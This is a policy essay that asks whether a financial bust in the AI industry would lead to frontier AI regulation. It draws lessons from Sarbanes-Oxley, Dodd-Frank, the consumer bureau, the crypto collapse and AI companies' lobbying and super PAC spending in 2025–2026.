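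In *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Harvard law professor John Coates (2007) defended the act as imperfect but likely to bring net benefits in the long run. He considered the new board for auditors its most important part, because auditing had been getting worse for years. Romano explicitly left the board out of her criticism, so she and Coates disagree less than their titles suggest. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, thought corporate governance had improved, but said there was still no definitive evidence on whether some provisions were worth their cost.

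Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX After Ten Years* and concluded that a full calculation of its costs and benefits wasn't yet feasible. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the studies provided only weak evidence that the act was the cause. Its costs, which were high for small companies at first, had fallen as regulators softened section 404, though the act itself remained largely intact.

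The history Romano recounts also reveals a problem with her case for calmer lawmaking. Levitt proposed his rule on auditors in 2000, when there was no crisis, and the industry defeated it. Without a crisis, legislators have time to read the research, but the best-organised companies also have time to block a bill. Romano recognises that Congress won't wait for calm, so she recommends that emergency laws expire unless Congress renews them. The Patriot Act had such clauses, and Blackman credits them with making Congress reconsider the act's most controversial powers after the panic of 2001 had passed, though Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006. For frontier AI, where the best tests may change within a year or two, an expiry date would force legislators to update the rules, but it would also give companies a chance to get rid of them.

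A rule can also be too narrow. An Institute for New Economic Thinking analysis of 200 years of corporate scandals and regulation found that rules usually follow scandals, but found no evidence that they reduce later misconduct. Companies adapt and move their activities to places the rules don't cover. This is a correlation across very different countries and periods, so it doesn't show that any particular law failed, but it suggests that a law aimed closely at one scandal may have little effect on the next.

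### What an AI bust might expose

If an AI bust followed the same course, new rules would address whatever misconduct the failures revealed. Their effect on severe risks would depend on the kind of misconduct.

| What the failures expose | Likely response | Effect on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Debts hidden in separate companies | Wider financial disclosure | Little |
| Sales that suppliers financed themselves | Disclosure or limits on such deals | Indirect: developers find money harder to raise |
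| False claims about what models can do | Fraud cases and checks on performance claims | Some: more independent testing, but mostly of usefulness |
| False claims about safety tests or security | Independent auditors, signed statements and protection for whistleblowers | Direct |

The top row most closely matches 2002. Ramzanali points out that Enron often used special-purpose vehicles, which AI companies now use to finance data centres. Using one isn't fraud, and Sarbanes-Oxley already requires listed companies to disclose more about them. A scandal would probably lead Congress to extend these disclosure requirements to private companies and their lenders.

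Practices that help cause a crash may escape regulation if they are legal. The British legislator Chi Onwurah worked for a telecoms equipment company that failed in the dot-com crash. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, she recalls that the company often lent customers the money to buy its products, and she sees the same circular financing in AI. Such loans made the telecoms collapse worse, but Congress didn't ban them afterwards. This is a reason to doubt that a bust alone would lead to Ramzanali's proposed ban on suppliers investing in their customers.

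The most useful scandal for frontier AI governance would be a developer lying about safety. If a company failed and its records showed that it had reported tests it never ran, or that a paid evaluator had ignored a dangerous result to keep the contract, Congress could adapt much of Sarbanes-Oxley. The law could create a public board to inspect evaluators, and it could bar evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test. It could also require chief executives to sign test results and make it a crime to knowingly sign false ones. Legislators would understand this approach because they already apply it to company accounts, and drafters could prepare the text in advance, as Levitt did.

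Such a lie may never come to light, however, and a developer can be honest about a dangerous model. Creditors and courts look for missing money after a bankruptcy, which makes accounting fraud easier to find, but they have less reason to look for missing safety tests. A law that required developers to keep test records, and to give them to a regulator if they went bankrupt, would make it more likely that someone checked for missing tests.

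A bust can also create a problem that didn't exist during the boom. The online toy shop Toysmart closed in May 2000 and tried to sell its customer list, although it had promised never to share the data. The FTC sued that July, and the list was eventually destroyed. In 2005 Congress changed bankruptcy law so that a failed company that had made such a promise could generally sell the data only after a court, advised by a privacy specialist, had reviewed the sale. This technology rule came directly out of the dot-com bust and took almost five years. The failure of a frontier developer would raise a similar question about who may buy its models, and a court might have to answer it within months.

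## What was regulated after the 2008 financial crisis

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and Congress authorised a rescue of the financial system 18 days later. Congress then took more than 21 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law regulating the firms it had rescued.

| Date | Vote | For and against | Republicans in favour | Time since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
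| 29 September 2008 | House, rescue law | 205–228 | 65 | 14 days |
| 1 October 2008 | Senate, rescue law | 74–25 | 34 | 16 days |
| 3 October 2008 | House, rescue law | 263–171 | 91 | 18 days |
| 11 December 2009 | House, Dodd-Frank | 223–202 | 0 | 15 months |
| 20 May 2010 | Senate, Dodd-Frank | 59–39 | 4 | 20 months |
| 30 June 2010 | House, final Dodd-Frank | 237–192 | 3 | 21 months |
| 15 July 2010 | Senate, final Dodd-Frank | 60–39 | 3 | 22 months |

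The rescue law let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. When the House first rejected it, the S&P 500 fell 8.8% in a day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). The Senate then added tax breaks and disaster relief for the Midwest, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*. Four days after its first vote, the House passed the bill with 58 more votes in favor than before. The additions won over some members, but the fall in prices clearly mattered too. So in the crisis that campaigners cite as a model, falling share prices first led Congress to pass a rescue.

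The government also lost bargaining power by providing support before it had finished the new rules. Ramzanali counts over 20 programmes that Congress created to support the economy during the crash. By June 2009, ten large banks had Treasury permission to repay $68 billion of rescue money, a year before Congress finished the rules. Congress therefore had to impose those rules by ordinary legislation on banks that no longer needed its help.

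### A large majority and a short window

Democrats won the presidency and larger majorities in both chambers in November 2008. Without those majorities Dodd-Frank would have failed, since ProPublica's *House Vote 413* records 173 House Republicans voting against the final version. But Democrats lacked the 60 senators they needed to end debate, and Democrat Russ Feingold opposed the bill as too weak and blamed Wall Street's lobbyists, Courthouse News reported. The few Republicans willing to support the bill could therefore demand changes. After negotiators from both chambers finished the bill, some legislators objected to a tax on banks that would have covered its estimated cost of $22 billion, and the negotiators met again on 29 June to replace the tax, according to Sidley (2010).

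President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than four months before Republicans won the House. If the bill had been delayed by six months, it would probably have failed. Supporters of AI regulation would start from a weaker position after a crash in 2027, because Democrats will control Congress but a president who has rejected AI guardrails can veto their bills.

### Warren's proposal for a consumer agency

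In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published the idea that became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Unsafe at Any Rate*. She noted that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could take out a mortgage with the same chance of losing it. Bank regulators focused mainly on banks' stability, and 52% of subprime mortgages in 2005 came from companies with no federal supervision. Bills against abusive mortgages never got out of committee, which Warren attributed to the industry's lobbying.

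Elizabeth Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods such as toasters and cots. It would set disclosure rules, collect data, review new financial products and require changes to dangerous ones before companies could sell them. She had first shown a working paper to researchers at the Tobin Project, a non-profit research network. John Edwards included the idea in his 2008 presidential platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. Members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills for the commission in March 2009, and the Obama administration proposed its own version that June.

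In the interval, experts argued about the design. In *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (Porter, Draut and colleagues, 2009), the law professor Katherine Porter objected that the product safety agency doesn't test or certify anything before sale. She preferred the Food and Drug Administration's model. Lenders would run trials of new credit products and give the regulator the results, and the riskiest products would carry a prominent warning. Supporters of frontier AI rules face the same choice between testing products before release and acting on harmful ones afterward.

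Congress chose the weaker model, giving the bureau power to write rules, examine lenders and sue them, but no general power to approve products before sale. It also exempted most car dealers and barred the bureau from capping interest rates. Some of Warren's ideas had already become law in the Credit CARD Act of May 2009, which the Senate approved 90 to 5. The act required statements to show how long a debt would take to clear at the minimum payment and restricted cards for people under 21. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, estimated that its limits on fees saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. Congress had written much of the detail into the statute, so the benefit depended less on a new agency.

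This is good evidence for preparing early, with some limits. Warren's essay already mentions a meltdown in subprime mortgages, so she didn't foresee the problem far in advance. Her proposal also fitted the damage almost exactly. And people remember her essay because it succeeded. Washington Free Beacon's *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency Because Elizabeth Warren Compared Mortgages* (2017), a hostile account, quotes her saying in 2011 that "not so many" ideas from such journals become law. Her case shows that a finished proposal can pass when the crisis is about its subject. A licensing scheme for frontier models would be just as finished, but it would address a different problem from the one raised by a purely financial crash.

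### Oversight of systemically important firms

Lehman and the insurer AIG had no regulator responsible for the danger that their failure posed to everyone else. Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the heads of the financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury secretary (LegiScan, *US HB4173*). If the council decides that the distress of a financial company outside banking could threaten the country's financial stability, it can place the company under the Federal Reserve, which then applies stricter standards. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets came under such standards automatically. They had to hold more capital, pass stress tests that simulate a recession, and write "living wills" explaining how to wind them down.

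Some of these ideas predate the crisis. *Too Big to Fail*, a 2004 book by Gary Stern and Ron Feldman of the Minneapolis Fed, warned that creditors expected rescues of large banks. In March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, the Treasury proposed making the Fed responsible for overall market stability. But nobody had a complete bill ready, and Congress put together the council and its powers during 2009 and 2010.

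The council designated four companies one at a time: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold most of its business, and the council released it in 2016. MetLife sued and won, with a judge ruling that the council should have considered the cost to the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left none of the four under the Fed's supervision. The automatic rule for banks led to fewer disputes about individual firms, but in 2018 Congress weakened it for dozens of banks by raising a single threshold.

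Drafters of a frontier AI law face the same choice between setting a threshold and naming companies individually. The EU's computing threshold for models with systemic risk resembles the $50 billion line. Developers would find it hard to contest, but it goes out of date as training becomes more efficient, and legislators can raise it. An agency that named dangerous developers individually could follow the technology more closely but would spend years in court. A law could combine the two by setting a threshold and letting a regulator add companies below it.

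### The Volcker rule

The third part bars banks with insured deposits from proprietary trading, which is trading for their own profit, and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. It is named after Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Fed. The idea goes back to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, and Volcker led a group that called for limits on proprietary trading in January 2009. Obama endorsed a ban only in January 2010, after the House had passed its bill. Few people thought proprietary trading had caused most of the losses, so Congress went somewhat beyond the immediate causes of the crisis.

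Regulators took much longer to write the Volcker Rule than Congress had taken to pass the law requiring it. They had to distinguish banks that buy bonds to resell to clients, called market-making, from banks that bet on bond prices, even though both hold the same bonds. They published a draft in October 2011, received more than 18,000 comments and finished in December 2013, over five years after Lehman failed. Banks had until July 2015 to comply with most of the rule. Regulators simplified it in 2019 and loosened its limits on funds in 2020.

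The ban may have made the corporate bond market less liquid. *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) found that newly downgraded bonds became harder to trade after the ban took effect, because the banks it covered did less market-making and other dealers only partly replaced them. Ramzanali's separation of AI models from data centres would raise similar problems of definition. Regulators would have to decide, for example, when software for managing chips becomes an AI product.

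Dodd-Frank left much of the rule-writing to regulators. Bloomberg's *Congress sends Obama Wall Street reform bill* (2010) warned that the effect of the law's 2,300 pages would depend on the regulators who implemented it. The law firm Davis Polk counted roughly 400 rules for agencies to write, and after three years the agencies had finished about two-fifths of them.

### Safer banks, then weaker rules

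Large US banks became better able to absorb losses. Among banks in the Fed's stress tests, common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, rose from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5% at the end of 2016. Dodd-Frank explains only part of this increase, because regulators from many countries also agreed on higher capital standards in those years.

It is less clear whether investors considered the banks safer. Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, found little sign of a large fall in risk in share volatility, option prices or credit spreads. They suggested that banks had become less profitable, so the market value of their equity offered less protection than their accounts implied. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, offered another explanation, inferring from borrowing costs that creditors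 thought a government rescue of the largest banks was much less likely than before Lehman's collapse. If so, spreads could stay high even though the banks were safer, because lenders counted less on a taxpayer rescue.

The main rollback of Dodd-Frank came in May 2018, almost ten years after the crisis. The House had passed a much broader repeal in 2017, but the Senate never took it up because Republicans lacked the 60 votes needed to pass it. The same 60-vote requirement had helped weaken Dodd-Frank in 2010. The narrower 2018 law passed with support from both parties, winning 67 votes in the Senate and 258 in the House. It raised the asset threshold for automatic strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, let the Fed decide how to treat banks above $100 billion, and exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule. The Fed loosened its own rules further in 2019.

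Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Fed's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder for officials to act. It estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Such a shortfall might have alerted supervisors earlier, though no ordinary liquidity rule covers a run that fast.

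Regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed in May 2023. These were three of the four largest bank failures in US history, yet Congress passed no new banking law in response. Officials had kept the losses from spreading, so most voters never felt them. An AI bust that bankrupted neoclouds and their lenders but did not hurt households might also lead to no new law.

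### The consumer agency in 2026

Senator Warren said in March 2026 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had returned more than $21 billion to consumers (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Second Court Ruling That Vought Cannot Starve CFPB of*). By December the bureau had nearly stopped enforcing the law. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report dated 1 December 2026 by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since changing its priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* reports that this case ended in a $1 fine, although the company had failed to account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits.

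Staff numbers fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, and the administration wants to cut them to 556. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) reported in June that an appeals court had stopped the administration from making the cuts immediately.

Congress had tried to protect the bureau from later Congresses by funding it from the Fed's earnings instead of the annual budget. But a 2025 budget law still cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12% of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5%, according to Orrick's *GAO issues report on status of CFPB's reorganization efforts*. The acting director, Russell Vought, then declined to ask for more money, relying on a government legal opinion that the Fed had no earnings to share while its interest costs exceeded its income. On 25 September 2026 a third federal judge rejected this reading and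 ruled that the director must request what the bureau reasonably needs, as Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* explains. Vought had left in August, but his successor was the bureau's chief legal officer, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*.

The bureau's latest rules were the easiest to remove. In December 2024 it finished a rule capping most overdraft fees at $5, and Congress and the president had overturned it by May 2025. Its main mortgage rules, in force since January 2014, had been amended but had survived three changes of president. Agencies that write frontier AI rules slowly would risk losing them the same way, because a new Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majority if the president agrees.

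State enforcement survived better than federal enforcement. After the bureau dropped a case that accused Capital One of misleading savers and costing them more than $2 billion, New York's attorney general filed a similar one. Supporters of a federal AI law therefore have a strong reason to resist preempting state laws, even if the federal rules are stricter than those of any state. In *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026), written a week after Democrats won Congress, the law firm Ballard Spahr still thought the bureau might not regain its former standing until January 2029, when the next president takes office.

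### Why reform fades

The law professor John Coffee has the best-known explanation for this pattern. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight intensifies after a crash and weakens as conditions return to normal. Coffee attributes the curve to unequal incentives to organise. Each voter or small investor loses too little from weak rules to have reason to follow them closely, while each large bank always has a great deal at stake. A crash briefly draws the public's attention, and ambitious politicians can then win support by leading the push for tougher rules. Once attention fades, the industry regains its advantage and can use it to influence the drafting of detailed rules, which few people follow.

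Coffee therefore thinks reformers should pass what they can after a crash, even if it is imperfect, because they won't get another chance in calm times. He rejects Romano's proposal that emergency laws expire, since the renewal vote would come when the public had stopped watching. For frontier AI, his argument supports putting the main duties in the statute itself, although Congress would then have to update them as testing methods changed.

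Erik Gerding's theory, in the book on bubbles already mentioned, is that officials loosen rules and enforcement in a boom, and that more people then break the rules because cheating is profitable and punishment looks unlikely. Each kind of loosening lets more money into the market, which raises prices again and makes the remaining rules look unnecessary. The 2018 rollback fits this theory, as the economy had been growing for nearly nine years and unemployment was 3.8%. If Gerding is right, a frontier AI law passed in a slump would be weakest in the next boom, when developers would be training their largest models.

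Neither theory explains the consumer bureau's decline well. The decline followed a change of president, and the bureau had been very active until a few weeks before. Republicans had opposed it from the start, even in 2010, when public anger at banks was high. Attention and booms may affect how far opponents can weaken a law, but a law that passes with three votes from the other party in each chamber has opponents from the day it takes effect. The Credit CARD Act, which passed with a much larger majority, has fared better.

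### Politics after financial crises in other countries

Evidence from other countries suggests that the political opening of 2009 was unusual. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers 20 advanced economies and more than 800 elections between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 13%. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and protests became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years. Ordinary recessions and other severe economic shocks didn't have similar effects.

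Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2014) reached a related conclusion in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, using data on about 70 countries since 1975. After financial crises, voters moved away from the centre, ruling coalitions weakened and oppositions became more divided. They concluded that the resulting stalemate makes major economic reform less likely. Both studies compare averages across very different political systems, and neither measures regulation of technology. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that a worse crash always makes laws easier to pass. A worse crash creates more demand for action, but it can also leave fewer legislators able to agree on what to do.

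US voters punished the Republicans, who held the presidency, in 2008 and gave the Democrats enough seats to legislate, but the Democrats then lost 63 House seats in 2010. Campaigners who want to use an AI crash would therefore depend heavily on when it happened relative to elections. A crash shortly before a presidential election would give them the best chance of a new government with enough seats to legislate, as in 2009.

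### How frontier AI differs from finance

Dodd-Frank added to a large existing system. Federal officials had examined national banks since the 1860s, and by 2008 several agencies had trained examiners, legal powers and access to banks' records. The new consumer bureau took over staff and duties from some of these agencies. Regulators also had an agreed measure of safety, the ratio of capital to assets, so Congress could tell them to require a higher one. In December 2026, no US agency had comparable powers over frontier developers, and researchers don't agree on a numerical measure of whether a model is safe. An AI law modelled on Dodd-Frank would have to set up a system of inspection as well as rules. Even experienced agencies needed almost three and a half years after the act to finish the Volcker rule.

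The other large difference is that Congress mostly regulated the harm that had just happened. Families had lost homes to bad mortgages and taxpayers had rescued failing firms, so the act dealt with mortgages and failing firms. *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) found that House Republicans were more likely to support help for mortgage borrowers in 2008 if more of their constituents had defaulted. After an AI bust, legislators would hear from constituents who had lost jobs or pensions, and from almost nobody harmed by a loss of control over AI.

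This focus on past harm can persist even among specialists. The Fed's main stress-test scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with very low interest rates, much like 2008. Rising rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The bank didn't have to take that year's test, but supervisors would have learned little about this risk from a test built around falling rates.

One encouraging exception is a section of Dodd-Frank that requires listed mining companies to report safety violations and deaths in their financial filings. Congress added it after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people on 5 April 2010, six weeks before the Senate passed its version of the bill. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, found that safety citations at the affected mines then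 fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, even though the information was already public elsewhere.

A similar section in a post-crash finance law could require listed AI companies to report failed safety tests and serious incidents to their shareholders. It would cover Google and Anthropic, which has been listed since November 2026, but not OpenAI while it stays private. Like the mining section, it would also need a visible event to prompt it, so supporters would want the text ready in case a serious AI incident happened while Congress was writing rules for data-centre debt.

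## Whether a bust weakens an industry's lobbying

In explaining why reform fades, Coffee assumes that an industry temporarily loses its political advantage after a crash. People who hope to use an AI bust make the same assumption about AI companies. But political influence has several parts, and a bust could reduce one without affecting the others.

| What a bust might reduce | What would show a fall |
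|---|---|
| Money | Lower totals in lobbying reports and election filings |
| Access | Fewer meetings with officials, fewer former officials on the payroll, or formal limits on contact |
| Credibility | Legislators return donations, stop repeating the industry's arguments or vote for bills it opposes |
| Unity | Companies or their trade groups take opposite sides on the same bill |

Spending is the easiest part of lobbying to measure because US companies report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter. The first reports covering the period when AI shares fell are due on 20 January 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet say whether AI companies had cut their spending.

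### Banks after 2008

The financial industry kept spending on lobbying after the crisis. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) reports that finance, insurance and property companies spent $437 million on federal lobbying in 1999 and 2000 and $720 million in 2005 and 2006. Those figures come from the research group now called OpenSecrets, whose later totals stayed at roughly $450 million to $500 million a year from 2008 to 2012. *The politics of bailouts* (Vukovic, 2021) shows that the number of financial firms that lobbied peaked in 2009. Spending, however, had been rising for years before the crisis.

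Some companies stopped spending on politics. Ameriquest, a subprime lender that had spent $20.5 million on political donations and lobbying from 2002 to 2006, closed in 2007. When the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, it ordered them to stop lobbying, a condition it could also set if it rescued an AI developer. But with a rescue and new rules at stake, the surviving firms more than replaced the lost spending.

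The best evidence on access comes from the Capital Purchase Program, through which the Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, used company filings to work out which of 537 eligible listed firms had applied. After allowing for size and financial condition, they found that several kinds of connection made approval more likely:

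- A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator added 9.1 percentage points.
- Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher, relative to the firm's size, added 7.6 points.
- A headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee added 6.3 points.
- Donations to members of the House Financial Services Committee that were one standard deviation higher added 5.0 points.

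When the test was repeated with connections that shouldn't have helped, such as lobbying of unrelated agencies and donations to candidates who lost, it showed little effect. Connected banks later performed worse than unconnected ones, which suggests that lobbyists weren't simply giving officials better information. In January 2009, the Treasury limited lobbyists' contact with officials about applications, but the programme had already been running for three months.

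Riskier banks may both lobby more and need more help, so this correlation could mislead. Vukovic therefore compared firms whose political allies had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election, by less than 1%, since luck largely decides such races. Among firms that received rescue money, an ally's narrow victory increased the amount by about 13%. This is better evidence of causation, though it covers only firms the government had already decided to help. Investors also seem to have expected favours. In a sample of 45 lenders, Igan and colleagues found that shares of lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules did worse than those of other lenders when Lehman failed and better when the government announced the rescue.

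Besides getting rescue money, banks could still block rules after the 2008 crash. In April 2009, less than eight months after Lehman failed, the Senate voted 51 to 45 against letting bankruptcy judges reduce struggling homeowners' mortgages, with twelve Democrats joining the Republicans. Dick Durbin, who sponsored the proposal, complained that the banks were still the most powerful lobby in Congress and "frankly own the place".

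Banks did worse when another industry opposed them. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 33 for Durbin's limit on the fees that large banks collect when customers pay by debit card. Retailers pay those fees, and the big chains had the money and political access that homeowners lacked. Supporters of frontier AI rules have no ally as rich as the retailers. Insurers, or companies that AI agents have hacked, might become such an ally.

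### How cryptocurrency companies recovered

The cryptocurrency industry is a closer parallel to AI because it was young, depended on investors and had many of the same backers. The total value of cryptocurrencies fell from about $3 trillion in November 2021 to less than $1 trillion at the end of 2022. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud a year later, had been one of the largest donors in US politics and had lobbied for a Senate bill on crypto trading. The bill stalled after FTX failed.

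Regulators then pursued the surviving companies. The SEC sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023, and in November Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. But Congress passed no restrictive law. Warren's bill to apply money-laundering rules to more crypto businesses never reached a floor vote. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, so a restrictive bill would have had little chance even without lobbying.

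In 2023, with prices still far below their peak, crypto companies and investors set up Fairshake, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both candidates lost. Most of the ads didn't mention cryptocurrency.

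President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, 32 months after FTX failed. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets equal in value to the tokens they issue and publish their reserves every month. The industry wanted these rules because they made it easier for banks and payment companies to use stablecoins. The Senate passed the act by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122.

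Rising prices helped this recovery. Bitcoin cost about $16,000 when FTX failed and over $100,000 in December 2024, so the industry had regained its wealth before it got its law. Its lobbyists could also blame the scandal on one criminal and argue that clear federal rules would have kept customers away from him. Courts ruled partly against the SEC in 2023, and Trump's election brought in new regulators, who dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025.

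Few voters cared much about cryptocurrency, so legislators had little to lose by supporting the industry. The defeats of Porter and Brown gave them a reason to fear opposing it, although Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points.

For perhaps a year, the industry was short of both money and political allies. Its opponents used that year mainly for enforcement, which the next administration could abandon without a vote in Congress. Campaigners who hope to use an AI bust should therefore prefer a modest statute to an ambitious series of lawsuits.

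### AI's political money in 2025 and 2026

AI companies were spending more on lobbying than ever when shares began to fall. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings total $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Nvidia had spent $640,000 in all of 2024. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the quarter, the most of any large technology company.

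Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal rules to override state laws, started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake's methods. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Its rival Public First supports stricter rules and opposes preemption. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave at least $40 million to a group linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. Meta concentrated on state politics. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races that year.

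Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Of its 48 candidates, 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of the power of money, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

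Leading the Future did badly when it took risks in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who each received more than $500,000 of support, also lost. Republicans did badly everywhere that night, so AI money probably didn't cause these defeats, but it couldn't prevent them.

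The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry had punished Bores, as Fairshake had punished crypto's critics, but the winner also wanted AI rules. The new Congress will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and were elected with Public First's help.

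Donations can buy access to politicians even when the election result was never in doubt. *The New York Times*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, found that the four main AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, often backing people likely to hold power in the next Congress. The industry also has access to the White House. The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that executives who met Trump in late September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects.

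The industry had lost some unity and credibility before its shares fell. In September, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These setbacks came from employees and public opinion, so the industry can divide without a bust.

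### Whose budgets would a bust cut?

Lobbying costs so little that a developer could keep paying for it through a severe bust. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter, about $1 for every $8,000 of its revenue. A company that dismissed half its researchers could still afford all its lobbyists, and it would have more reason to keep them if it wanted a rescue or feared new rules.

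| Source of political money | Spending | What pays for it | Likely effect of a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Advertising | Small |
| Google | Usually over $3 million a quarter | Advertising and cloud computing | Small |
| Microsoft | At least $2 million a quarter | Software and cloud computing | Small |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million in the third quarter | Chip sales | Moderate: customers order fewer chips |
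| OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.53 million and $2.11 million in the third quarter | Sales and investors | Moderate: money is tighter, but lobbying costs little |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million on the midterms | Venture capitalists and founders | Large: donors' wealth depends on technology shares |
| Public First | Over $63 million on the midterms | Anthropic and AI safety donors | Large: much of the money depends on AI companies |

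The quarterly figures for Google and Microsoft come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, both companies spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it. Google and Microsoft's steady spending suggests that they treat lobbying as a permanent cost.

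Election money is more exposed to a bust because a few rich people give most of it and can stop at any time. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms and intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. If its donors lost half their wealth, they might give less. But Fairshake's founders raised money in a slump because they thought hostile regulators threatened their businesses, and AI investors could reach the same conclusion.

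A bust could also hurt supporters of frontier rules more than their opponents. Anthropic, the main corporate source of money for stricter rules, still depends partly on investors, while Meta can pay for its lobbying from advertising revenue. The donors with Anthropic stakes whom Todd described would also lose money. If both sides lost their election money and the large companies kept their lobbyists, the balance would shift against new rules.

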